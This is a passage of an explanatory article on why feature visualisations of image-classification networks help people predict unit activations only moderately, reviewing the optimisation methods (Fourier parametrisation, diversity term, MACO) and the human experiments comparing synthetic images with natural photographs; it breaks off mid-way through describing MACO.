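# Why feature visualisations give people only moderate help in predicting what a neural network responds to

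## Feature visualisations and the tasks used to test them

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a computer optimises until one part of a neural network responds to it very strongly. Researchers use these images to work out what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the optimised image in the same way, as the preferred stimulus of one part of an artificial network.

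For a decade, nobody measured whether feature visualisations help people predict what the inner layers of a network respond to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) then found that the visualisations helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. In most later experiments, photographs helped about as much as the visualisations or more. Understanding why the visualisations might help only moderately requires knowing how they are made and what people have to do in the tests.

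### Units and activations

The networks in the early experiments are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer below. Every filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, with high values where the local pattern fits the filter. Researchers call this grid a channel or a feature map. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) gives the usual formula for the value of channel $u$ at position $p$:

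$$a_u(x,p)=\sigma\big((W_u * f(x))(p)+b_u\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ the output of the layer below, $W_u$ the filter, $b_u$ a constant, $*$ the sliding operation (convolution) and $\sigma$ a simple non-linear function, typically one that turns negative values into zero. Averaging over all positions then gives a single number for the whole image:

$$a_u(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} a_u(x,p)$$

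Here, a unit is one such channel and its activation is this average. The average discards location, so a strong match in one corner can give the same value as a weak match across the whole picture. Borowski and colleagues took their values before the function $\sigma$ was applied. These values can be negative, so the team could also look for images that activate a unit very little.

Training, rather than a person, determines what each unit responds to, so people have to find this out afterwards. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-classification network and found units that matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

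### Climbing from noise

The plain way to learn what excites a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activation. These are the unit's natural exemplars. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the alternative, activation maximisation, which builds an image from scratch:

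$$x^*=\arg\max_x a_u(x)$$

There is no way to solve this exactly, so the computer climbs. It starts from an image of random noise and calculates the gradient of the activation: for every pixel, how much a slight change in its value would raise or lower the unit's response. It shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the response, and then does the same again with the new image:

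$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a_u(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The procedure resembles the one used to train a network, except that it adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

On its own this works badly. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that came out of such a climb for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier. The network duly classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it is coloured speckle. Researchers therefore add regularisation, meaning constraints that keep the image from looking like noise. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general objective as

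$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; a_u(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less realistic. One common choice, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so comes out large for speckle. The number $\lambda$ fixes how much activation one is willing to give up for realism. At zero the speckle returns. With total variation and a very large $\lambda$, the result is an even wash of colour whatever the unit.

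There is no formula for "looks like a photograph", so researchers have to choose an approximation as $R$. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-made constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. The objective is still used, for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which applies it to groups of neurons that contribute to a classifier's decision.

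### The method behind the experiments

Borowski and colleagues made their synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). They also used the same network, InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on photographs from the large ImageNet collection.

The channel objective maximises the response of a whole channel, which corresponds to the activation as defined above. One could instead maximise the response at a single position in the grid, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used the channel objective. Every position counts towards the average, so repeating the preferred pattern across the picture raises the channel's response.

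The second ingredient, the Fourier parametrisation, changes how the computer describes the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry gradual shifts between light and dark to fine ones that carry edges and speckle. The computer adjusts the coefficients $z$ of these waves in place of the pixels, and the image follows from

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and the weights $w$ boost the broad waves. A step of a given size now alters large shapes more than fine grain. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treated colour in a similar way: they measured how the colour values vary together in the training photographs and removed that correlation from the coordinates of the search. None of this moves the peaks of the objective. It does change which peak the climb is likely to reach, and they could not tell for certain whether it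 only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

Random transformations do much of the remaining work against noise. At each of 2,560 steps the computer pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. Only then does it take the gradient. In effect it maximises the average activation over many slightly moved copies of the image:

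$$\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_u(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)))\big]$$

with $\tau$ standing for a random transformation. Speckle that excites the unit only when every pixel sits in exactly the right place loses its effect after a small shift, and the search drops it. So this recipe has no separate term $\lambda R(x)$ for noise. The choice of coordinates and the transformations take its place.

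The last ingredient, the diversity term, comes in when one wants several images for the same unit. Climbs from different noise tend to end in similar pictures. To push them apart, the method computes for each image $a$ a table $G_a$, the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions. This is a rough description of the image's texture and style. The term

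$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

is higher when the tables differ, and the computer maximises it together with the activations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give an example of what this buys. A single optimised image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, as though the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which pointed to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and among them was a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The term has a cost, though: the pressure to differ can also put things into the images, stray eyes for instance, that have nothing to do with the unit.

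Newer methods change parts of this recipe. For instance, Fel and colleagues fix the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and optimise only how the waves line up.

### What optimisation is supposed to add

Although photographs are easy to collect and look at, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert justify the extra work of optimisation by saying that it separates the things that cause a response from the things that merely occur alongside those causes.

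Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it most will show dogs' faces, because in photographs the eyes nearly always appear with a muzzle, ears and fur. A unit that responds to the whole face could have much the same top photographs, so a person would struggle to tell the two units apart. Feature visualisation instead starts from noise and changes the image to increase the unit's activation. If a muzzle doesn't increase the activation, the gradient won't favour adding one, so the result should show eyes for the first unit and a face for the second. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, use this example to explain the method's appeal. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, make the strongest claim for it. In their view, the optimised image establishes a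 causal link, since everything in it is there because it made the neuron fire more. They use photographs as a complement, to test how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of image also excites it.

Zimmermann and colleagues point to ways this otherwise good argument could fail. Regularisation also shapes the image, so the unit does not strictly account for everything in it. Knowing a function's peak gives little information about its values elsewhere. Finally, viewers might still learn nothing from an image that isolates the cause perfectly, and reasoning about gradients cannot rule this out.

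### One trial of a simulation task

Tests of that last point go back to a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's actual output, even when the model is wrong. They also describe a counterfactual version, in which the person says how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that forward tests have taken many forms with little agreement on procedure, so a score can be interpreted only alongside the details of the test.

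For a unit, the output to predict is its activation. Asking people for a number would be hopeless, so Borowski and colleagues used a two-alternative forced choice: the participant must pick one of two options and cannot abstain. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar phrase "binary forced choice" for something else, a test in which people pick the better of two explanations.)

In a standard trial, the participant sees two groups of reference images at the sides of the screen, nine that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Depending on the condition, the reference images are all synthetic or all photographs. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the centre, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant chooses the one they think also activates the unit strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3 beside it, which records their confidence.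 There is no time limit, and the screen shows the right answer after the click. The experimenters didn't mention units or channels to lay participants. They told them that the images on one side were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be another favourite. Some trials had no reference images, to measure how well people do without an explanation.

Guessing gives 50% correct, so scores overstate how often people know the answer. Someone who knows the answer in 60% of trials and guesses in the rest will score about 80%.

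A score well above both 50% and the score without references shows that the reference images helped people. It is limited evidence of what they learned, because the queries in this experiment are extreme cases. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know the best that people could do, so they took each unit's strongly activating queries from the top 200 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Someone who can tell a strongly activating photograph from a weakly activating one at these extremes may still be unable to rank two photographs that activate the unit moderately.

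Participants can also succeed by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references all look like one of the queries, the other query must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60% of trials for one of two networks.

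The task's most important limitation for the claim about causes is that it does not test whether participants can tell a unit that responds to a dog's eye from one that responds to its face. A participant who mistakes an eye unit for a face unit will still correctly choose the photograph of the dog. Testing the difference requires removing the eye and leaving the rest of the face. Zimmermann and colleagues do roughly this in their occlusion task. The two queries are copies of one photograph, each with a square patch in a different place, and the participant picks the copy that activates the unit more.

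### Five explanations

Researchers have offered or implied five reasons why feature visualisations do not help people more in such tasks. All five could be true at once, so the question is how much each one explains.

1. People find unnatural images hard to read, so the information may be in the picture without reaching the viewer.
2. The images leave out context and variety, including the surroundings in which a pattern usually occurs and the weaker or different forms of it that also excite the unit.
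3. The network handles optimised images differently from photographs, so that what drives the response to the one may not be what drives the response to the other.
4. Many units have no single meaning to show, because they respond strongly to several unrelated things.
5. The test favours photographs, since the queries are photographs too and a participant can go by resemblance.

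## How much the images helped in the main experiments

Two studies supply the main figures for the standard task. Borowski and colleagues tested one network in a laboratory in 2020. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to test nine networks with more than 1,900 people online.

### The laboratory experiments

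Besides the problems with regularisation and extreme responses, Borowski and colleagues worried that researchers might be publishing only the most attractive feature visualisations. They added photographs as a simple baseline for judging the synthetic images.

InceptionV1 consists mostly of nine stacked modules, each of which sends its input through four parallel branches with different filters. For Experiment I, the team randomly drew one unit from every branch of every module, 36 in all. They then added one hand-picked unit per module that looked especially easy to interpret, for a total of 45.

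For each unit, the researchers ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by activation. They planned to take the top 200 and the bottom 200, split each group by rank into ten bins of 20, and put one photograph from every bin into each of 20 sets. Each set would then hold nine reference photographs and one query photograph from each end, and no participant would get much stronger examples than another. Because of a small bug in the code, the sets drew on only 110 photographs from each end. The strongly activating query came from the photographs ranked 91st to 110th, and the weakly activating query from the 20 at the very bottom. These are still extreme cases, since 110 photographs are about 0.2% of the collection.

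Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit. In Experiment I, each participant also got new query photographs whenever a unit reappeared in another condition. This variation makes the scores noisier, but it keeps the result from depending on a few unusually clear or unclear pictures.

Ten people took part in Experiment I, all of them familiar with convolutional networks. They sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest, 60 centimetres from the screen. Each judged all 45 units under three conditions: with synthetic reference images, with photographs and with no reference images, for a total of 450 answers per condition. Because the same people worked under all three conditions, a difference between conditions can't come from one group being more able than another. The team also varied whether participants saw the synthetic images or the photographs first.

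Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 with experience of such networks and 13 without, and used 80 units from five of the nine modules. Twenty of these units had already appeared in Experiment I. The experiment mainly compared four ways of presenting the reference images. One matched Experiment I exactly, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. Each participant answered 20 trials of this kind with synthetic images and 20 with photographs. Every trial included reference images.

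Both experiments included catch trials, in which one of the queries was a copy of a reference image, making the answer obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II, so inattention can explain very few of the mistakes on the real trials.

### What participants scored

The table gives the share of correct answers when participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. The ± figures are two standard errors of the participants' average scores, which is roughly a 95% confidence interval.

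| | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I (10 people, 45 units) | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | close to 50% |
| Experiment II (23 people, 80 units) | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | no such condition |

With only the query photographs and no reference images, participants did little better than guessing, so nearly all of the gain above 50% must come from the reference images. The synthetic images therefore helped, but reference photographs helped clearly more in both experiments. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a baseline. Participants were also faster and more confident with reference photographs. People without experience of neural networks did about as well as those with it.

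The difference between the two kinds of image is unlikely to be due to chance. In Experiment II, the test for an effect of image type gave F(1,21) = 230.2, with p below 0.001. The F statistic compares the variation a factor produces with the variation left over, and it stays near 1 when the factor has no effect.

The score for photographs hardly changed between the experiments, while the score for synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. The nine hand-picked units in Experiment I can't explain the whole drop, because participants who scored 72% on the 36 random units would have needed more than 100% on those nine to average 82%. The new units and new participants probably both contributed, and the constant switching between four formats might have too. The drop makes 82% a less dependable figure for synthetic images than 92% is for photographs, and the gap between the two formats is somewhere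 from 10 to 19 points.

Photographs helped more than synthetic images across most of the network. Participants did reasonably well in nearly all modules and in all four kinds of branch, though the lowest and highest modules seem to have been slightly harder with either kind of image. Borowski and colleagues expected synthetic images to be especially helpful in the early layers, which respond to simple things such as stripes and colours, but they did not find this.

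Photographs helped more on average, but not necessarily for every unit. For one unit in the last module, nine of the ten participants chose correctly after seeing synthetic images and four after seeing photographs. For a unit in the sixth module, these numbers were reversed. With only ten answers per unit, a few such cases will turn up by chance among 45 units.

### A test built for high scores

Borowski and colleagues aimed for the "best performance possible" to estimate the most the images can help. Besides the extreme queries, unlimited time and feedback described earlier, they used nine references from each end because people in a pilot had preferred nine to four. The first author also explained the task to each participant in person and made sure they understood it.

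If people had failed under such favourable conditions, there would have been little point in testing harder ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later tested harder conditions and found that scores drop sharply when the queries are even slightly less extreme.

The favourable conditions applied to both kinds of reference image, so they do not obviously create the gap in scores. They may even hide some of it, because scores on an easy task tend to bunch near the top, and 92% leaves little room for improvement.

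The synthetic images may not have been the best possible. The team used Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's published settings for every layer, and they acknowledge that tuning these to each layer might have raised the scores. They also tested only one way of making the images, and left open whether others would do better.

### What "moderately helpful" means

To correct these scores for lucky guesses, let $k$ be the share of trials in which a participant knows the answer. The expected accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)/2$, which gives

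$$k=2a-1$$

By this measure, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images in Experiment I and 44% in Experiment II. With photographs, they knew it in 84% and 82%. The measure is crude because people often have a hunch that is neither knowledge nor a pure guess, and because it counts answers reached by elimination as known. But it gives a fair idea of the proportions, with synthetic images providing between half and three quarters of the benefit that photographs did.

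Participants also made more mistakes with synthetic images than with photographs. In Experiment I, they chose wrongly in 18% of trials with synthetic images and 8% with photographs. In Experiment II, the error rates were 28% and 9%, so mistakes were about three times as common with synthetic images.

"Moderately helpful" therefore means that people did clearly better with the images than with none, but clearly worse than with a simple alternative, photographs. Without the comparison to photographs, 82% would have looked like a success. No absolute scale exists for how good an explanation is, so, as Borowski and colleagues point out, researchers can only compare methods within a study, usually against a baseline.

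The baseline also takes little computation, because a single run through the dataset finds the top photographs for all the units of a network. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made synthetic images for their study, one batch for one unit took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics processor, and the tuning procedure needed several batches per unit.

### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked whether the first study's result applied only to InceptionV1, a network that was nearly ten years old by 2023, and whether larger networks and larger training sets make units easier to understand. More training data might help because networks trained on more data make decisions that agree more closely with people's, which may mean that they rely on similar features. A larger network might help because it has more units to spread its features over, so fewer units should have to respond to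 several things at once.

They picked nine networks that differ in size, architecture, training data and training method. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1.

| Network | What it adds to the comparison | Reference images |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | the original network, with 6.8 million parameters | both kinds |
| ResNet-50 | a widely used design, and the basis of three variants below | both kinds |
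| WideResNet-50 | wider layers | both kinds |
| DenseNet-201 | more layers | both kinds |
| Robust ResNet-50 | training that makes it resist small hostile changes to an image | both kinds |
| Clip ResNet-50 | pre-training on 400 million images | both kinds |
| ConvNeXt-B | a recent convolutional design, with 89 million parameters | both kinds |
| ViT-B | a vision transformer, which does not rely on stacked convolutions | photographs only |
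| Clip ViT-B | the same, with pre-training on 400 million images | photographs only |

The two transformers have no synthetic condition because there was no accepted way to make feature visualisations for them. The usual method produced no coherent images. One published adaptation produced intelligible images by adding large amounts of noise, but Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel regarded this as little more than a random search for images that happen to excite the unit. Their comparison of the two kinds of image therefore covers seven networks.

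The researchers drew 84 units from each network. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because picking from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more units. The whole study covers 767 units.

Researchers had tuned the existing settings for making synthetic images on GoogLeNet, and these worked badly on other networks. Even two units in the same layer sometimes needed different settings. To make the comparison fair, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the settings for each unit. They optimised the images for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient no longer shrank. They then looked for the largest weight on the diversity term at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. This partly answers the objection that the synthetic images did worse only because nobody had tuned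 them. But a high weight on diversity can also bring irrelevant things into the images, and a lower one might have made them clearer to participants.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw units from one network with one kind of reference image, and completed at least five practice trials followed by 40 real ones. The team recruited until 63 people had passed the quality checks for each combination of network and image type, which gave 30 answers per unit. The checks excluded people who failed more than one of five catch trials, rushed or took unreasonably long, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time.

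Only 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed every check. The first public version of the dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), has slightly lower counts, with over 120,000 responses and over 69,000 that passed. These totals also include trials with harder queries. The comparison of image types in the standard task covers 16 combinations of network and image type. Each combination had 63 people who did 40 trials each, which gives about 40,000 answers in total, still far more than the 910 answers per image type behind the two laboratory figures in the first table.

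### How the networks compared

Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all seven networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel report that people were about 80% correct with photographs for every network, but they show the individual scores only as bars. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues quote two exact values from that study, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer ViT-B. Robust ResNet-50 had one of the best scores for synthetic images, but people still scored far higher on it with photographs.

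The finding from 2020 extends well beyond one old network. Zimmermann and Brendel worked on both studies and used the same task, so the two are not independent. But the second study adds a much larger sample of units, new networks and a different group of people.

The score of about 80% for photographs is lower than the laboratory's 92%, although the online study used more extreme queries, taken from the 20 photographs ranked just behind the top 180 in ImageNet's training set of over a million images. Crowd workers reading instructions on a screen may do less well than people with an experimenter beside them, and most of the networks were new to the online study. Treating either figure as a fixed property of photographs would be unwise. The ranking of photographs and feature visualisations is more stable than their scores.

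Newer networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt-B and the transformers scored slightly lower, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic images, scores seemed to fall as networks became better at classifying ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they had decided beforehand would matter in practice, so they could have missed a smaller difference.

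Colin and colleagues have since cast doubt on the ranking of the networks. In the control experiment described earlier, participants who had to rely on elimination chose correctly in 60% of trials for ResNet-50 but in only 53.6% for the transformer. Relative to these baselines, the transformer did better, with a gain of about 27 percentage points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. This weakens any claim that one network is slightly easier to interpret than another. It has little effect on the comparison of image types, because the control used only photographs and so gives no corrected score for synthetic images.

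Scores differed much more between units within one network than between networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had little success finding what makes a unit easy to predict. The position of a unit's layer helped to predict the score with photographs only in the two networks trained on 400 million images, where units in later layers were easier. Two other properties that they suspected would make a unit easier did not predict the scores: having its activation concentrated in one spot of the image, and responding to few images.

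They then checked whether people understood the same units well from photographs and from synthetic images. There was a moderate correlation for a few networks, but no general trend. If people struggled mainly because some units have no clear meaning, the same units should be hard with both kinds of image, and the correlation should be strong. The weak correlation suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the synthetic images or in how people read them. This evidence is only suggestive, because with 30 answers per unit, a score near 80% has a standard error of about seven points, and noise of this size would weaken even a strong correlation.

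### Studies since 2023

These results are between three and six years old, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the direct comparison between synthetic images and photographs. Some researchers treat the matter as settled. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model (2025)* shows its participants photographs that strongly activate a feature. It mentions optimised images only in a footnote, as a less effective option that tends to be less interpretable in transformers.

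Recent experiments with people were designed to answer other questions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, kept the task of Borowski and colleagues but used only photographs, because they wanted to compare single units with combinations of units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature fires together, so we can't tell from their scores which of these helped.

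Most of the other studies compare synthetic images with each other. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an occlusion task for MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, and for the older method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, with a control group that saw no images. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of synthetic images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The study's own method, EnergyDPS, scored higher than MACO. These ratings measure how clear an image seems, and people can find an image clear without being able to predict anything from it.

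*VITAL* (2025) comes closest to repeating the earlier experiments. It introduces a method that steers the synthetic image towards the activation patterns that real photographs produce inside the network. In a test modelled on those experiments, 42 people answered questions about nine randomly chosen inner units of ResNet-50. They were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older Fourier method. The nine units were split among the three methods, so each method received 126 answers. VITAL therefore led MACO by eight correct answers, and MACO led the Fourier method by only two.

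The 95% for VITAL does not show that synthetic images now help people as much as photographs, which scored 92% in the first laboratory experiment, because the VITAL test was probably easier. The Fourier method scored 87% in that test, while the similar method that Borowski and colleagues used scored only 72% to 82% in their experiment. Photographs might also have scored higher in the VITAL test, but *VITAL* reports no condition in which participants saw them.

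## First explanation: people find unnatural images hard to read

People learn to see by looking at solid objects, and photographs show such objects too. Feature visualisations, by contrast, tend to repeat fragments of a pattern across the whole picture, sometimes in colours the real object doesn't have and often without clear boundaries between one thing and the next. According to the first explanation, such an image may contain everything a person needs to predict the unit's response, but in a form that people have had no practice reading.

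The synthetic images of Borowski and colleagues nearly always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as their photographs did, so the images must contain whatever excites the unit. But networks can respond to things that people cannot recognise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use this to explain why an unregularised climb from noise ends in speckle. Photographs consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness and colour, but networks are very sensitive to faint, fine-grained changes, so following the gradient often adds fine detail and moves the image away from anything that resembles a photograph. Regularisation removes the worst of the speckle, but people may still be unable to read what remains.

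Fel and colleagues, who develop new visualisation methods, suggest that photographs helped people more in laboratory experiments partly because feature visualisations lack realism, and partly because people saw them without any other kind of explanation. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which presents a method for altering photographs instead of starting from noise, makes the same suggestion.

If this explanation is right, people should be slow and unsure with synthetic images, and they should improve with practice. Their scores should also rise if the images look more natural but contain the same information. This last prediction is the most useful to test, because people would also be slow and unsure if the synthetic images contained less information.

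### Slower and less confident answers

Borowski and colleagues recorded how long each answer took and how confident the participant was. In the correctly answered trials of Experiment I, participants chose the highest confidence level much more often with photographs than with synthetic images, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average. So synthetic images took more effort even when people answered correctly. Experiment II had the same pattern.

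The interviews afterwards fit these measurements. A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to understand. Four said their first "gut feeling" about the images was more reliable, which suggests people may sometimes pick up information they cannot put into words.

The team also asked participants directly how intuitive the images were. Participants saw synthetic images and photographs that strongly activated the same unit, and moved a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how well the synthetic images made sense of the photographs. The researchers chose three units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer, because their visualisations looked easy to interpret. Even so, the average ratings were close to neutral, and individual ratings varied widely. Participants in Experiment II rated the same units again at the end. Their average ratings rose slightly, but the increase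 was statistically significant for only one of the three units.

In the online study of nine networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people were more confident with photographs than with synthetic images for every network tested with both. With photographs, confident answers were also more often correct than unconfident ones for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most, so people generally could not tell when a synthetic image had helped them. This is a problem for researchers inspecting a network, because they have no answer key and must rely on feeling that they have understood.

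The first explanation predicts all of these findings, but most of them are weak evidence for it. People would also hesitate over a natural image if it had little to do with the question. The spread of the intuitiveness ratings is somewhat better evidence, since everyone rated the same images and the differences must therefore come from the viewers. But the ratings measure people's impressions of synthetic images, and the online results suggest that these impressions are a poor guide to how much people have learned from the images.

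When Borowski and colleagues looked through the images for individual units, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and they could not say how the participants had done it. An image that looks meaningless may therefore still help people choose correctly.

In other cases the information may be missing from the picture. For one unit in the lowest module, the photographs clearly showed a contrast between horizontal and vertical stripes, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers suspected that the diversity term and the untuned settings contributed to this. If the lines really do run in every direction, practice won't help a viewer work out which direction the unit prefers. Seven of the ten participants still answered correctly for this unit with synthetic images, compared with eight with photographs.

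### Experts did no better than lay people

If people struggle with synthetic images because the images are unfamiliar, we might expect people who work with them to do better. Borowski and colleagues expected this too, and designed Experiment II partly to test it. Most of the 10 experts in the experiment knew about both convolutional networks and feature visualisation.

The experts and the 13 lay participants did about equally well, with no significant difference (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = .44). Both groups did better with photographs, and the size of that advantage did not differ significantly between them (p = .53).

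The team then divided the experts into those who only knew about convolutional networks, those who had read about feature visualisations and those who had used them. With synthetic images, the groups with more expertise scored lower in Experiment I and higher in Experiment II, but these trends mean little because some subgroups contained only one person. The researchers also thought that computational neuroscientists might have an advantage, because many of them know similar images made for the brain cells of monkeys and rodents. In Experiment I, the neuroscientists scored about the same as people who worked on computer vision or machine learning.

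These results make it unlikely that people need technical knowledge to use the images. People who know what a channel is and how the images were made apparently see no more in them than people who think of each one as a computer program's favourite image. The results also rule out any large benefit from the kind of experience the experts had.

The lack of a clear advantage for experts doesn't rule out the first explanation. Even researchers who regularly use feature visualisations have seen far fewer of them than ordinary scenes, and have rarely predicted a unit's response from them and then checked the prediction. If human vision is poorly suited to these images regardless of experience, experts and lay people would struggle equally. The groups were also small, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of a few percentage points.

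A better test would give people weeks of practice with feedback and measure whether their scores approached those for photographs. The experiment gives only a hint of what would happen. Lay participants in particular said that the feedback after each trial helped them find new strategies, but the images seemed only slightly more intuitive to them by the end.

If legibility were the main obstacle, people who saw synthetic images should also have done much better on the nine hand-picked units of Experiment I than on the 36 random ones. They did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = .18). The difference was even weaker with photographs (p = .59). When the researchers pooled both kinds of image, the advantage of the hand-picked units became significant (p = .035), so there may be a small effect. Even for the hand-picked units, photographs helped more than synthetic images.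 This is modest evidence against the first explanation, because there were only nine hand-picked units.

### A network with clearer visualisations

The experiments so far leave the images as they are. Changing the network can make the images clearer without changing the method used to generate them.

A tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make an ordinary classifier give a completely different answer, even if people can't see the change. To prevent this, researchers can make the network "adversarially robust" by training it on images altered in this way until it classifies them correctly. A robust network has fewer ways to raise a unit's activation by adding faint speckle than an ordinary one, so when researchers create a feature visualisation, the optimisation has to make changes that people can see. Earlier work had therefore suggested that robust networks produce better visualisations.

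Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's study included a robust and an ordinary version of ResNet-50, which have the same architecture. With synthetic images, people did substantially and significantly better on the robust version. Their scores for it were significantly higher than for every other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs still helped far more, though.

This is some of the better evidence for the first explanation. People scored about 80% with photographs for every network, so the robust network's units were probably not much easier to predict in general. The synthetic images must have improved in some way, and their clearer appearance is an obvious candidate.

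There are other possible explanations, though. Robust training changes what the units respond to, and it may also make the network process synthetic images more like photographs, which would support the third explanation instead. GoogLeNet was not robustly trained, yet its score did not differ significantly from the robust network's. Researchers had developed the recipe on GoogLeNet, so good settings may matter as much as robustness.

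The remaining gap is also hard to interpret, because visualisations from a robust network still don't look like photographs and people may have trouble reading them. The comparison shows that clearer images can come with better predictions, but not how well people would predict responses if the images were fully natural.

### How MACO makes images look more natural

Another approach keeps the network and changes how the computer makes the image. Fel and colleagues developed MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation) after noticing a problem with the older Fourier method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. When they used the older method to make images for the output units of a vision transformer, the images had far more energy in the fine waves, which carry speckle, than ImageNet photographs do. They had not seen this problem in older networks such as VGG, and they suspect that boosting the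 broad waves, which worked for those networks, is not enough for very deep ones.

Each wave in an image has a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude says how strong the wave is, and the phase says how far it is shifted, and therefore where its light and dark bands fall. One can write the full set of waves as

$$z=r\,e^{i\varphi}$$

where $r$ contains the magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. An edge appears where many waves line up, so the phases determine most of the visible structure. Experiments on human vision suggest that people rely mainly on phase to recognise objects. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes and searches only for phases:

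1. The computer calculates the magnitude of each wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and takes the average. It needs to do this only once, because every unit gets the same magnitudes.
2. It combines these magnitudes with a set of starting phases and turns the waves into an image.
3. It crops a random part of the image, enlarges it and adds some noise. The crop covers about a quarter of the image on average.
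4. It passes the result through the network and calculates how a small change in each phase would affect the unit's activation.
5. It shifts the phases to raise the activation, leaves the magnitudes alone and starts again from the new image. In the published tests, it did this 256 times.

As a formula, this is

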